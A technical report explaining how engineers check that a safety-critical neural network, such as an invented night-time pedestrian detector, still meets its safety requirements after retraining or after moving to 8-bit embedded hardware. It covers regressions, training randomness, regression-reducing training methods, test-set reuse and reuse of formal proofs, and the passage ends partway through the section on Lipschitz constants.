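# Keeping a Deployed Neural Network Within Its Safety Requirements After Retraining or a Change of Platform

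## Background: safety requirements, trained parameters and the device a network runs on

A neural network is a mathematical function that passes an input, such as the pixels of a camera image, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by numbers called weights, adds others called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear rule to the result. The weights and biases are the network's **parameters**. A training program adjusts them repeatedly until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the correct answers.

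Some of these networks go into products where a wrong output can injure someone, such as a car that brakes for pedestrians. Before release, engineers check the network against **safety requirements**, which are checkable conditions it must meet for the product to be acceptably safe. They do this with one set of parameters, usually on the computers that trained the network. The manufacturer may then retrain the network on new data, which changes the parameters, or move it to a small processor inside the product, which changes the arithmetic, software and hardware used to run it and often involves rounding the parameters. In either case, someone has to decide how much of the earlier evidence still applies.

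### From training data to an installed network

Engineers first collect and label examples, keeping some away from the development team for later checking. They also choose the arrangement of layers, with the parameters not yet set, which *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2018) calls the model structure. Training then sets the parameters. In the notation of *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), it selects one function from a family *h*<sub>θ</sub> by picking a value for θ, the full list of parameters. That white paper, which has contributors from Airbus, Thales and Renault among others, covers only offline learning, where training finishes before the product enters service. This report has the same restriction, as a product that keeps learning while in use raises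 further problems.

Once training ends, engineers freeze the network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes the next steps in its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Engineers remove whatever the network needed only for learning and turn the parameters from variables into constants. They convert the result into a format that the product's software can read. They may then optimise it for a smaller processor, for instance by using arithmetic that needs less computation, and finally they build it into the program or circuit that will run. EASA allows optimisations at this stage only if they leave the network's behaviour and performance unaffected, within stated tolerances. Any other optimisation must go back to the learning stage to be verified.

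**Quantization** means storing and computing a network's numbers with fewer bits. Training computers commonly use 32-bit floating point, which has about seven significant digits. Embedded processors have little memory and power, so they often use 8-bit integers, which range from −128 to 127. With a step size of 0.01, a weight of 0.3172 becomes the integer 32, which stands for 0.32. This error is tiny, but a network may contain millions of such roundings. A result above 127 does not fit in an 8-bit integer, so the designers must specify what the device does with it.

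Because a device rounds intermediate results, the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 100,000,000 to −100,000,000 and then adding 1 gives 1. Adding 1 to −100,000,000 first gives −100,000,000 after rounding, so the final total is 0. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) examine the consequences for aircraft software in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, a paper from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. They note that a compiler can change the result by moving an intermediate value from a high-precision register into memory, where the device rounds it.

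The **trained model** is the network as it runs in the software and hardware used for training. The **device model** is the same network as it runs on the embedded product, including its number format, compiled code and processor. A **platform change** is any difference between the two in number format, software or hardware.

### Writing a safety requirement down

The strictest kind of requirement has this form:

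> For every input *x* in the domain *D*, the output *f*(*x*) lies in the safe set *S*.

Here *f* is the function the network computes, and *S* contains the outputs that the safety engineers can accept. *D* should cover the inputs that can arise in the **operating domain**, the conditions in which the product is meant to work and for which its makers argue that it is safe. The car industry calls this the "operational design domain", and it includes conditions such as road type, weather, time of day and maximum speed.

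This form suits a network with a few physical inputs. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), a widely used method from the University of York, gives the example of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers proved that a neural-network implementation of ACAS Xu produces no inconsistent alerts. The network's inputs are quantities with known ranges, so *D* is easy to write down.

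Camera images are another matter. No formula picks out every image that shows a pedestrian, and no detector finds them all. Requirements for such networks therefore usually take a statistical form:

> Pr( *f*(*x*) ∉ *S* ) ≤ *p*, for inputs *x* drawn from the operating domain.

The failure rate must not exceed a bound *p*. This rate depends on how often each kind of input occurs, so the requirement is incomplete until someone specifies those frequencies.

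*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) shows how engineers derive numerical requirements from hazards. SMIRK is an emergency braking system built and tested in simulation. Its top-level requirement is to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The developers split this into two hazards. The system could miss a pedestrian, which may be fatal, though the driver can still brake. It could also brake for no reason, which can be fatal too and which the driver has almost no chance to counteract. From these hazards they derived requirements for the network. For objects that the radar estimates are less than four seconds from impact, the network must miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy, and locate them within 50 centimetres of their true position. The 93% comes from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance.

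A single overall rate can hide differences in performance between operating conditions. Kuwajima and his co-authors, all at the car-parts maker DENSO, proposed a separate table of required performance for each combination of weather and time of day. In their sample figures, a detector must recognise 90% of pedestrians on a fine day and 85% on a rainy night. *CUBICS* (2026), a framework for estimating the performance of safety-relevant components from field data, similarly pairs each operating situation with a probabilistic guarantee about particular failures, such as missed detections.

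### An example for the later sections

The following case is **invented**, and later sections return to it. A manufacturer has a pedestrian detector for night driving. Its test suite holds 10,000 night cases, each with a pedestrian whom the detector ought to find, and 500 of them show wheelchair users. There are two requirements:

- the detector misses at most 2% of the 10,000 cases, which is 200;
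- it misses at most 4% of the 500 wheelchair cases, which is 20.

The manufacturer trains the detector in 32-bit arithmetic. In the car it runs in 8-bit arithmetic.

The second requirement is there because the first barely protects wheelchair users. A detector could miss 100 of the 500, one in five, and still pass the overall test if it missed at most 100 of the other 9,500.

The smaller group also gives weaker evidence about how a detector will perform on the road. Suppose a detector misses 15 of the 500 wheelchair cases, or 3%, and so passes. If the 500 are a random sample of the wheelchair users whom cars will meet at night, a 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 1.7% to 4.9%, which includes rates above the limit. With 150 misses in the full 10,000 cases, the interval is narrower, from about 1.3% to 1.8%. Passing a fixed test does not by itself establish a low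 failure rate on the road, which also requires an argument about how the test cases were chosen.

### Four functions where people tend to speak of one

After one round of retraining, "the detector" can refer to at least four different functions. The **old version** is the network before its parameters change, and the **new version** is the network afterwards. Each version exists both as a trained model and as a device model.

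| | Trained model (32-bit, training computers) | Device model (8-bit, processor in the car) |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | *f* | *g* |
| New version | *f′* | *g′* |

Retraining moves the manufacturer down the table, and a platform change moves it across. Any two of the four functions may give different outputs for some input. After an update, *g′* decides whether the car brakes, but most of the evidence on file may concern *f*, which uses different parameters and runs on a different device.

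Moving down the table can produce a **regression** (unrelated to regression in statistics), which is an input or group of inputs that the old version handled correctly and the new version does not. A regression does not necessarily break a requirement, because the new version may lose some cases and gain more. Engineers cannot easily confine the effects of retraining to the behaviour they wanted to fix. In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) borrow the phrase "Change Anything Change Everything" to describe how altering a small part and training again changes the whole model. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) notes that even benign updates can have severe side effects, especially catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses abilities it had learned earlier.

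The **replication margin** is the largest difference between the trained model's outputs and the device's outputs that still satisfies every requirement. For example, SMIRK requires position estimates to fall within 50 centimetres of the truth. If the trained model's worst error on the test set is 42 centimetres, the device's estimates can differ from the trained model's by up to 8 centimetres without breaking the rule on any test case. If the worst error were already 50 centimetres, the margin would be zero and the device would have to reproduce the trained outputs exactly, as Valot and colleagues observe of this kind of requirement.

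### What tests, proofs and operating experience are about

A test provides evidence only about the function and inputs tested. If the manufacturer runs the 10,000 night cases on its training computers, it learns how *f* behaves on those cases. To learn how *g* behaves on them, it must either run them again on the car's processor or show that the two functions agree closely enough. Under EASA's guidance, developers must likewise assess how differences between the training platform and the one used for verification could affect the network, unless they carry out the complete verification on the target platform.

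A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, which no test can. The usual tool is a **sound verifier**, a program that never declares a property proved when it is false of the object it analyses. That object is a mathematical description of the network, often one with exact real-number arithmetic, which neither the training computer nor the car uses. The proof therefore applies to an idealised *f*, and someone must still show that the property holds for *g*. A proof can also be correct but irrelevant. Hawkins and colleagues remark that a guarantee for one image, under pixel changes smaller than 0.06, is little help in predicting how the network will perform in rain.

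They recognise both gaps in their guidance. Developers who test away from the target system must show that the test platform represents the operational one well enough, and those who rely on proofs must show that the formal model represents the learnt model. The guidance does not develop either claim further.

Operating experience is the only one of the three that comes from the product in real use. It concerns both *g* and everything around it, on the roads and in the weather that customers happened to meet. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that looks for a pedestrian in several consecutive frames and goes with the majority, so the system makes up for a miss in any single frame. A clean record is evidence that the car works, but the network could still have missed pedestrians in a fair number of frames. Experience also accumulates slowly. The 2018 DENSO survey cites estimates that road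 testing would need hundreds of thousands to hundreds of billions of miles to give statistically significant results.

None of this evidence is directly about *g′*. To use it for the updated car, a manufacturer must also argue either that *g′* is close enough to the function the evidence describes or that the requirement holds despite the differences.

### Safety cases, records and an early list of open problems

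That argument belongs in a **safety case**, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers have to keep it up to date. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls for maintaining it throughout the system's operational life, and the AMLAS guidance requires developers to repeat the AMLAS deployment stage for every update. **Change impact analysis** identifies which claims and pieces of evidence a change may have invalidated. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends it for every safety-relevant change, including fine-tuning, and adds that a better average benchmark score is not enough to justify releasing an update.

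Engineers need to know what changed in a neural network before they can analyse the change, and this takes unusual record-keeping. They can read the design of an ordinary program, but a trained network has only its parameters, which explain very little by themselves. According to a 2018 paper from DENSO, developers of safety-critical systems must at a minimum record the model structure, the training data and the training system, including its settings, initial parameters and random number seeds, so that someone else can reproduce the training. Kuwajima and colleagues repeated the advice a year later and added learning rates to the list. The seeds matter because two training runs that differ only in their seed can produce different parameters, and so different functions. These records let engineers recreate the old version and trace what went into the new one, but they do not show that the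 new version is safe.

Methods for showing that a changed network still meets its requirements were largely missing when Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson surveyed the field in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019). They divided the life of a network into data management, learning, verification and deployment, and catalogued the methods available at each stage. Of a dozen deployment methods, only two supported updating. One manages the switch between versions, and the other controls how many versions a fleet contains. Neither shows that the new version still meets its requirements. For platform changes, they warned that a different number format can undermine earlier results. One remedy they listed was to use the same numerical precision in training and operation, which our invented manufacturer has given up by using an 8-bit processor. They also listed six open challenges in deployment,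 including detecting in time that operating conditions have drifted from the training data.

Ashmore and colleagues suspected that updating methods were scarce because hardly any manufacturer then had many autonomous systems in use. Two years later, the white paper by Delseny and colleagues still left out implementation in software and hardware and covered maintainability only marginally. ED-324, the aviation standard for machine learning, remains a draft. EUROCAE, the European standards body preparing it with the engineering society SAE, lists 31 December 2026 as the target publication date on its *WG 114* page.

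## How retraining can break behaviour that had been accepted

The invented manufacturer now retrains its pedestrian detector on a larger set of night images. The old version missed 180 of the 10,000 test cases, including 10 of the 500 with wheelchair users. The new version misses 150, so the overall miss rate falls from 1.8% to 1.5%. But it misses 30 of the wheelchair cases, or 6%, which is above the 4% limit.

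The twenty extra wheelchair misses add 0.2 percentage points to the overall miss rate, but misses in the other 9,500 cases fall from 170 to 120, which takes off 0.5 points. The overall rate therefore falls by 0.3 points, and anyone who looked only at that rate would release the new version.

### Counting the new errors

When two versions run on the same labelled cases, each case has one of four outcomes, as *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) sets out. Both versions are right, both are wrong, only the new one is right, or only the old one is right. Researchers call a regression on a single case a "negative flip". Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, a paper from Amazon, defined the **rate of new errors**:

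> rate of new errors = (cases that only the old version gets right) ÷ (all cases)

Two other figures are easily confused with this one. The **net change in accuracy** is the number of fixes minus the number of new errors, as a share of all cases. **Total disagreement** counts every case on which the versions give different answers, so it includes the fixes too. Where more than two answers are possible, it also includes cases that both versions get wrong in different ways.

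The manufacturer's totals fix the net change at 30 fewer misses, but they leave the number of new misses open. It cannot exceed 150, because the new version misses only 150 cases altogether. It must be at least 20, because misses among wheelchair users rose from 10 to 30. Both extremes fit the totals:

| Outcome | Fewest new misses | Most new misses |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both versions | 9,800 | 9,670 |
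| Missed only by the new version | 20 | 150 |
| Missed only by the old version | 50 | 180 |
| Missed by both versions | 130 | 0 |
| Total disagreement | 70 | 330 |

Without the separate count for wheelchair users, the lower limit would be zero. To find the exact figure, engineers must compare the two versions' results case by case, which they can do only if they have kept the old version or its result on every case.

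Matching the two versions' results case by case also shows how far to trust the improvement. If the versions were equally good and the cases were independent, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one version as the other. With 70 disagreements, a gap of 30 or more would then arise by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons, but with 330 it would arise roughly once in ten. The rise in misses among wheelchair users is harder to attribute to chance. Even in the least clear case, with 30 new misses and 10 fixes, a gap that large would arise by chance only about twice in a thousand comparisons.

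### Why a small change in parameters proves little

An engineer might argue that the parameters hardly moved, so the behaviour cannot have changed much. A made-up detector with two weights shows what is wrong with this. Its last step combines two features of the image, one for how much something looks like walking legs and one for how much it looks like wheels:

> score = 1.0 × legs + 0.6 × wheels

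The detector reports a pedestrian if the score is above 0.65. A wheelchair user with a legs value of 0.2 and a wheels value of 0.8 scores 0.68, so the detector finds them. A bicycle against a railing, with values of 0.1 and 1.0, scores 0.70 and causes a false alarm. The manufacturer retrains the detector on pictures of parked bicycles, and the weight for wheels drops to 0.5. The bicycle now scores 0.60 and no longer causes a false alarm, but the wheelchair user also scores 0.60, so the detector misses them. Someone on foot, with values of 0.9 and 0, scores 0.90 before and after retraining.

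Only one parameter changed, by 0.1. The wheelchair user's score was 0.03 above the threshold, so a drop of 0.04 in the weight would have been enough to push it below. Real networks have millions of weights, and a single weight can affect the response to a great many inputs, so engineers cannot tell by inspection which cases will get worse. "Change Anything Change Everything" therefore describes these networks well. Kuwajima and colleagues recommend meeting additional requirements by changing the surrounding system instead of the network where possible.

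A large change in parameters can also leave a network's behaviour unchanged, so the size of the change is a poor guide to its effect. For example, swapping two units within a layer, along with all their connections, alters many parameters but not the function the network computes. Engineers can sometimes prove a limit on how far a given change in parameters will move the outputs, but they have to calculate it for the particular network.

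An image classifier is especially likely to get worse at recognising its old classes when an update adds new ones. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*. They attribute the errors to interference from features learned for the new classes and to smaller margins, the gaps between the score of the correct class and that of its nearest rival. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The old network got 33.3% of images from the original classes wrong. A network trained in the ordinary way on the enlarged set of classes got 40.4% of the same images wrong. Of all these images, 14.0% were classified correctly by the old network but wrongly by the new one.

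A network can also lose an ability when the examples that require it are removed from the training data or become a smaller share of them. Training lowers the average error on the examples in the training set. If the manufacturer trains only on new winter images, that average does not include errors on summer images, and the network may perform much worse in summer, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Keeping the old images helps, but adding new ones still changes the proportions. Suppose 5,000 of the original 100,000 training images show wheelchair users, and the manufacturer adds another 100,000 images of people on foot. The wheelchair share falls from 5% to 2.5%, so errors on wheelchair users count half as much in the average that training minimises.

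More data of the same kind can also cause regressions. Yan and colleagues trained an old network on half the images in each category of ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and a new one on all of them. The error rate fell from 28.6% to 23.7%, but the new network made new errors on 4.0% of the test images. In a further experiment, the new network started from the old one's parameters and still made new errors.

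### Randomness between training runs

New errors appear even when the data, model structure and settings stay the same, because training usually starts from random parameters and goes through the examples in a random order. Yan and colleagues trained the same large classifier twice from different starting parameters. Both copies classified 78.3% of the ImageNet test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If those differences split evenly, as the equal accuracies suggest, replacing one copy with the other would introduce new errors on 5.2% of the images without improving overall accuracy.

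*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) measured this variation on a much larger scale, training a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart. Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. The runs were therefore almost equally good on new images of the same kind, and differed mainly in which images they got wrong. Jordan also reproduced an earlier finding that changing a single bit in the starting parameters can make runs disagree as much as changing all the random choices, although the result depended on how long training lasted.

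This is reassuring about average performance if the test images resemble the training images. Jordan trained 1,000 copies of another network on ImageNet and estimated how much their true accuracy varied. The standard deviation was 0.03 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.26 on sketches of the same kinds of object. A manufacturer has most reason to worry about conditions that its training images barely cover, and in those conditions one training run may perform enough worse than another to affect safety on the road.

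Two studies from 2026, using quite different data, found large changes in individual results while the averages stayed steady. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained small networks on nine chemistry datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks, each on a fresh random sample of the training data. Depending on the dataset, pairs of networks differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but gave different answers for 8.0% to 21.8% of the test items. "Prediction churn", a term that dates from 2016, counts every disagreement, so the disagreement figures include items where a wrong answer became right.

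In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) retrained each model 100 times on the same data with different random choices. In a simulation with 500 training examples, the accuracy of their larger network stayed very close to 73.3%. But for a person whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, near the decision threshold, the middle 95% of its risk estimates spanned about 14 percentage points. Decisions changed mainly for people near the threshold. When the researchers drew new training data each time, the range grew to 49 points. They describe the two effects as comparable in size, but these particular figures do not support that.

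Some disagreement between versions is normal. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) found that two networks that differ only in their random training choices disagree about as often as each one is wrong. Measuring total disagreement does not require labelled images, so a manufacturer could do it on raw footage from its cars, but the figure would not show which version was right.

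To separate the effect of new data from chance, researchers need to know how much results vary when the training procedure stays the same. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, uses retraining with only the random seed changed as the control for any claimed effect. The variation between its training runs was roughly twice the sampling error. The car manufacturer could repeat its old training procedure several times and count the wheelchair misses in each run. If they ranged from 8 to 33, the rise to 30 might be due to chance rather than the new images. The new version would still fail its requirement, but removing those images would probably not fix it.

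### Regressions in released models and in resistance to attack

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examine models that developers have released. Their main comparison covers five updates within families of open language models, with versions dating from December 2023 to April 2025. They divide the number of new errors by the number of cases the old version got right, which gives a higher rate than dividing by all cases.

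Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by 23.6 percentage points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, but Llama 3.1 failed 228 of the 1,139 problems (20.0%) that Llama 3 had solved. Accuracy on 3,000 multiple-choice questions rose by 2.1 points from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, but 365 of the 1,245 correct answers became wrong, which is 29.3% of those answers and 12.2% of all the questions. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, since Qwen2.5 got about 41% of the questions right and the losses were concentrated among answers given with low confidence.

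Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which correct answers an update would spoil, using the models' confidence and several measures of how far the outputs or internal values had shifted. No signal worked best across all tasks and updates. Prastalo and Jablonka had more success in chemistry. They retrained once more and ranked the test items by how much the predictions for them changed. The top 30% of items contained between 58% and 100% of the flips, depending on the dataset. This ranking could help engineers decide what to examine first, but using it in place of the whole test suite would be risky, because it missed 42% of the flips on the worst dataset.

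An update can also damage a property that ordinary tests do not measure. An adversarial example is an input with small, deliberately chosen changes that make a network answer wrongly. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) simulated replacing each of seven published image classifiers with each of the others. They searched for new attacks against every network, because an attack on the old version may not work on the new one. Even when the replacement was more resistant on average, about 2% to 6% of the test images changed from resistant to vulnerable.

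### Training methods that penalise new errors

Engineers can discourage regressions during training by comparing the new version with the old one. Yan and colleagues proposed **focal distillation**, which adds a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

> loss = error on the labels + sum over examples of (α + β × *c*) × distance between old and new outputs

Here *c* is 1 if the old version gets the example right and 0 otherwise. The number α sets how strongly the new version should imitate the old one on all examples, and β increases that strength where the old version is right. They used α = 1 and β = 5 when they trained the same type of network twice on ImageNet. The old network's error rate was 30.24%, except in the last row, where both versions were averages of 16 networks and the old one's error rate was 26.07%.

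| Training method | Error rate of new version | New errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Extra weight on examples the old version gets right | 29.34% | 5.72% |
| Imitating the old version equally on all examples | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Averaging 16 networks | 25.98% | 1.70% |

Focal distillation removed almost two thirds of the new errors and lowered accuracy by 0.18 percentage points. The loss of accuracy was greater when the new version had more to learn. In the experiment that doubled the training data, focal distillation cut new errors from 4.0% to 2.9%, but the error rate was 24.8%, compared with 23.7% for ordinary training, so more than a fifth of the improvement from ordinary training was lost. Applying the method too strongly gave worse results than ordinary retraining on both measures. In the first experiment, raising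 β to 20 increased the error rate to 33.6% and new errors to 6.9%.

Averaging many networks reduces both kinds of error, but the product must run all of them, which few small processors can do. The benefit also depends on how the networks differ. Prastalo and Jablonka found that averaging networks trained on the same data did not consistently reduce churn when that data changed between versions. Averaging five networks, each trained on a different random sample, cut churn by 40% to 54%. When they trained two networks jointly on different samples, with a penalty when their outputs differed, churn was typically 45% lower than with two networks trained separately.

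Ricci and colleagues designed their method for updates that add classes. During training, they add a constant to the scores of the new classes, which makes those classes easier to recognise and forces the network to learn wider margins for the old ones. They then remove the constant, which by itself would make the network worse at recognising the new classes. To prevent this, they also train the network to imitate the correct outputs of two others, the old version and a separately trained new one. On CIFAR-100, new errors fell from 14.0% to 9.3%, compared with 11.9% for the better version of focal distillation. The overall error rate was 38.6%, slightly lower than the 39.1% from ordinary training. Training the second new network takes extra computation. On ImageNet, one variant had the fewest new errors, 6.0%, but raised the overall error rate from 32.9% to 34.1%.

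All of these methods leave some new errors. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes an approach that starts with a strict constraint, requiring new errors to be zero or below a set limit, and then relaxes it into a penalty during training. Training can then accept some new errors in exchange for lower error elsewhere, so the original limit may no longer hold. The paper's method leaves the answers unchanged and adds only the option of not answering, so the system can withhold a correct answer but cannot replace it with a wrong one.

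Another option is to keep both versions of the network and send risky inputs to the old one. Sheng and Lu tested this on three combinations of update and task, sending 10% of inputs to the old version. Accuracy clearly improved in only one, by 1.8 points. In the other two, using the old version lost about as many correct answers as it recovered, or more. A car would also need enough memory for both versions.

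### Why fewer regressions is weaker than meeting a requirement

If the old version passed a test and the new version makes no new errors on it, the new version passes too. If there are even a few new errors, this no longer follows, and engineers must count the new version's misses against each limit. The rate of new errors also does not include mistakes that the old version already made. An exact copy of the old version makes no new errors, but if the old version failed by missing 25 of the 500 wheelchair cases, the copy fails too.

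An update that improves a network on one measure can make it much worse on another. Angioni and colleagues applied focal distillation to one of their updates, using ordinary images. Compared with installing the new network directly, this reduced the error rate from 12.9% to 5.4% and new errors from 3.3% to 1.1%, but it raised the error rate under attack from 40.7% to 84.1%. A manufacturer that tested only ordinary images would have missed the harm. Their own method adds attacked images to the comparison with the old version. It kept the error rate under attack at 40.5%, but lost most of the improvement on ordinary images, where the error rate was 11.8%.

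A comparison that finds no regressions also covers only the cases in the test suite. If a new version finds all 490 wheelchair users whom the old version found, and those cases are a random sample, the true rate of new misses could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Angioni and colleagues prove that training under a limit on regressions approaches that limit as the number of examples grows, but their result applies to average loss and gives no guarantee for an individual input. Engineers also need to make the comparison on the device models.

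### How a test set loses value

A test result is most informative when the test cases have not influenced the network in any way. In the process that Ashmore and colleagues describe, engineers whose network fails its test collect more data or train again. By then they know which cases it missed, and they may look for training images that resemble those 30 wheelchair users. The next version may pass because it has improved on those cases, without improving as much on wheelchair users in general.

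Repeated attempts weaken the test even if nobody looks at individual cases. Suppose every version that the manufacturer trains would miss 5% of the wheelchair users its cars encounter, which is over the limit. Each version would have about an 18% chance of passing the test by missing 20 or fewer of the 500 cases. If ten versions had independent results, the chance that at least one passed would be about 86%. Real versions share many errors, which lowers that figure, but each further attempt still adds to the chance of a false pass.

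Jordan's experiment with the divided test set shows that such a selection can bring little benefit. Of 60,000 fully trained runs, the one that scored best on the first half of the images did no better than average on the second half. The result was similar with 1,000 fine-tuned copies of BERT-base, a language model. The top 15% on one set of examples were only 0.09 percentage points better than average on another. With the larger BERT-large, runs that did well on one set tended to do well on the other, because training was unstable and some runs were truly worse. Engineers can find out which situation they are in only by testing the selected version on cases that were not used to select it.

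The manufacturer could therefore use half of its wheelchair cases during development and keep the other half for a final check, but the smaller test would give a less certain result. For a version that misses 3.2% of its test cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.0% to 5.1% with 500 cases and from about 1.6% to 6.2% with 250. The reserved half also declines in the same way if the manufacturer reuses it for successive updates. To keep the test as strong as it was at first release, the manufacturer has to film more wheelchair users at night.

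## When a proof about the old version still holds for the new one

A proof that every input in a region *D* gives an output in the safe set *S* does not lose value with reuse, as a set of test images does. But the proof is about the old network *f*, and after retraining the car will run software derived from the retrained network *f′*.

Engineers could prove the property again from the beginning, but for networks used in automated driving this can take an enormous amount of computation, and a manufacturer may retrain many times. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, therefore asked how much of the old proof engineers can keep. They start from this problem:

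The existing proof shows that the old network's output *f*(*x*) lies in the safe set *S* for every input *x* in *D*. It remains to prove that the new network's output *f′*(*x*) lies in *S* for every *x* in *D* or in Δ, the set of added inputs.

Δ contains any inputs engineers have added since the first proof, perhaps because cars met conditions outside *D*. If only the parameters have changed, Δ is empty.

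Cheng and Yan assume that engineers have kept at least one by-product of the old proof: bounds on each layer, a simplified network or a Lipschitz constant. Each allows a check much smaller than a full proof. A successful check shows that the property still holds for the new version. If the check fails, the new version may still be safe, but engineers have to show this another way.

### Bounds on each layer

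Many verifiers work through a network one layer at a time. They use *D* to calculate a set *B*<sub>1</sub> that contains everything the first layer can produce, then use *B*<sub>1</sub> to calculate a set *B*<sub>2</sub> for the second layer, and so on. If the set for the last layer lies inside *S*, the property holds. These sets are usually larger than necessary because exact ones would take too long to calculate.

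To reuse the sets for the new version, engineers check that:

- the new first layer takes every input in *D* or Δ to a point in *B*<sub>1</sub>;
- each later layer takes every point in the set before it to a point in its own stored set;
- the last layer takes every point in the set before it to a point in *S*.

If all of these hold, every input passes from one stored set to the next and ends in *S*. Each check involves only one layer and is independent of the others, so engineers can run them in parallel. They can also check several layers together. With six layers, for example, they might keep only *B*<sub>2</sub> and *B*<sub>4</sub> and make three checks of two layers each. These checks take longer but can succeed where single-layer checks fail.

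### One changed weight, worked through

Cheng and Yan illustrate their method with a small network that has two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, each between −1 and 1. Its first two layers include four neurons, which are the individual numbers that a layer calculates:

> *n*<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> − 2*x*<sub>2</sub>)
> *n*<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(−2*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)
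> *n*<sub>3</sub> = ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>)
> *n*<sub>4</sub> = ReLU(2*n*<sub>1</sub> + 2*n*<sub>2</sub> − *n*<sub>3</sub>)

ReLU is a common nonlinear rule that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. Considered separately, *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> can each reach 3, and *n*<sub>3</sub> cannot fall below 0, so *n*<sub>4</sub> is at most 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 − 0 = 12. Suppose the old proof stored the bounds *n*<sub>2</sub> ≤ 3 and *n*<sub>4</sub> ≤ 12, and showed that the later layers give a safe output whenever *n*<sub>4</sub> ≤ 12.

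Cheng and Yan next enlarge the range of inputs. Suppose instead that the range stays the same and retraining changes the first weight in *n*<sub>2</sub> from −2 to −2.1. At *x*<sub>1</sub> = −1 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1, *n*<sub>2</sub> is now 3.1, which is above the stored bound of 3, so the one-layer check fails. Recalculating the bound for *n*<sub>4</sub> from the separate bounds does not help, because 2 × 3 + 2 × 3.1 = 12.2, which is above 12.

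The engineers can instead check both layers together. A high value of *n*<sub>1</sub> requires a high *x*<sub>1</sub> and a low *x*<sub>2</sub>, while *n*<sub>2</sub> requires the opposite, so no input makes both as large as the separate bounds allow. The sum 2*n*<sub>1</sub> + 2*n*<sub>2</sub> is a convex function of the inputs, which means that its maximum over the square of possible inputs occurs at a corner:

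| *x*<sub>1</sub> | *x*<sub>2</sub> | *n*<sub>1</sub> | *n*<sub>2</sub> | *n*<sub>3</sub> | 2*n*<sub>1</sub> + 2*n*<sub>2</sub> | *n*<sub>4</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 3.1 | 0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting *n*<sub>3</sub> can only lower the result, so *n*<sub>4</sub> is at most 6.2. This is below 12 and the later layers have not changed, so the rest of the old proof still applies.

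In the old version, *n*<sub>4</sub> never exceeded 6, so the stored bound was twice as high as necessary. That slack made the proof reusable, because the new value of 6.2 would have failed the check if the engineers had stored the exact maximum of 6. It can therefore be worth storing the loosest bounds that still lead to a safe output.

A layer with hundreds of neurons is too large to check by hand, so Cheng and Yan write the check as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and give it to a solver. If one stored set is too small for the new version, engineers can replace it with a larger set and work forward through the later layers. Once the result fits inside a later stored set and the checks on the remaining layers hold, the proof is complete. If it never fits, they have to verify the whole network again.

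### A simplified network and a Lipschitz constant

Some verifiers prove the property for a smaller, simplified network, which they construct so that its outputs over *D* include every output the original can produce there. If all the simplified network's outputs are safe, so are the original's. The proof also holds for the new version if the simplified network's outputs over *D* include all of the new version's outputs there. Engineers can establish this by simplifying the new version and showing that the result is the same smaller network.

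A Lipschitz constant limits how quickly a function's output can change. If the constant is ℓ, then for any two inputs *a* and *b*:

> |*f*(*a*) − *f*(*b*)| ≤ ℓ × |*a* − *b*|

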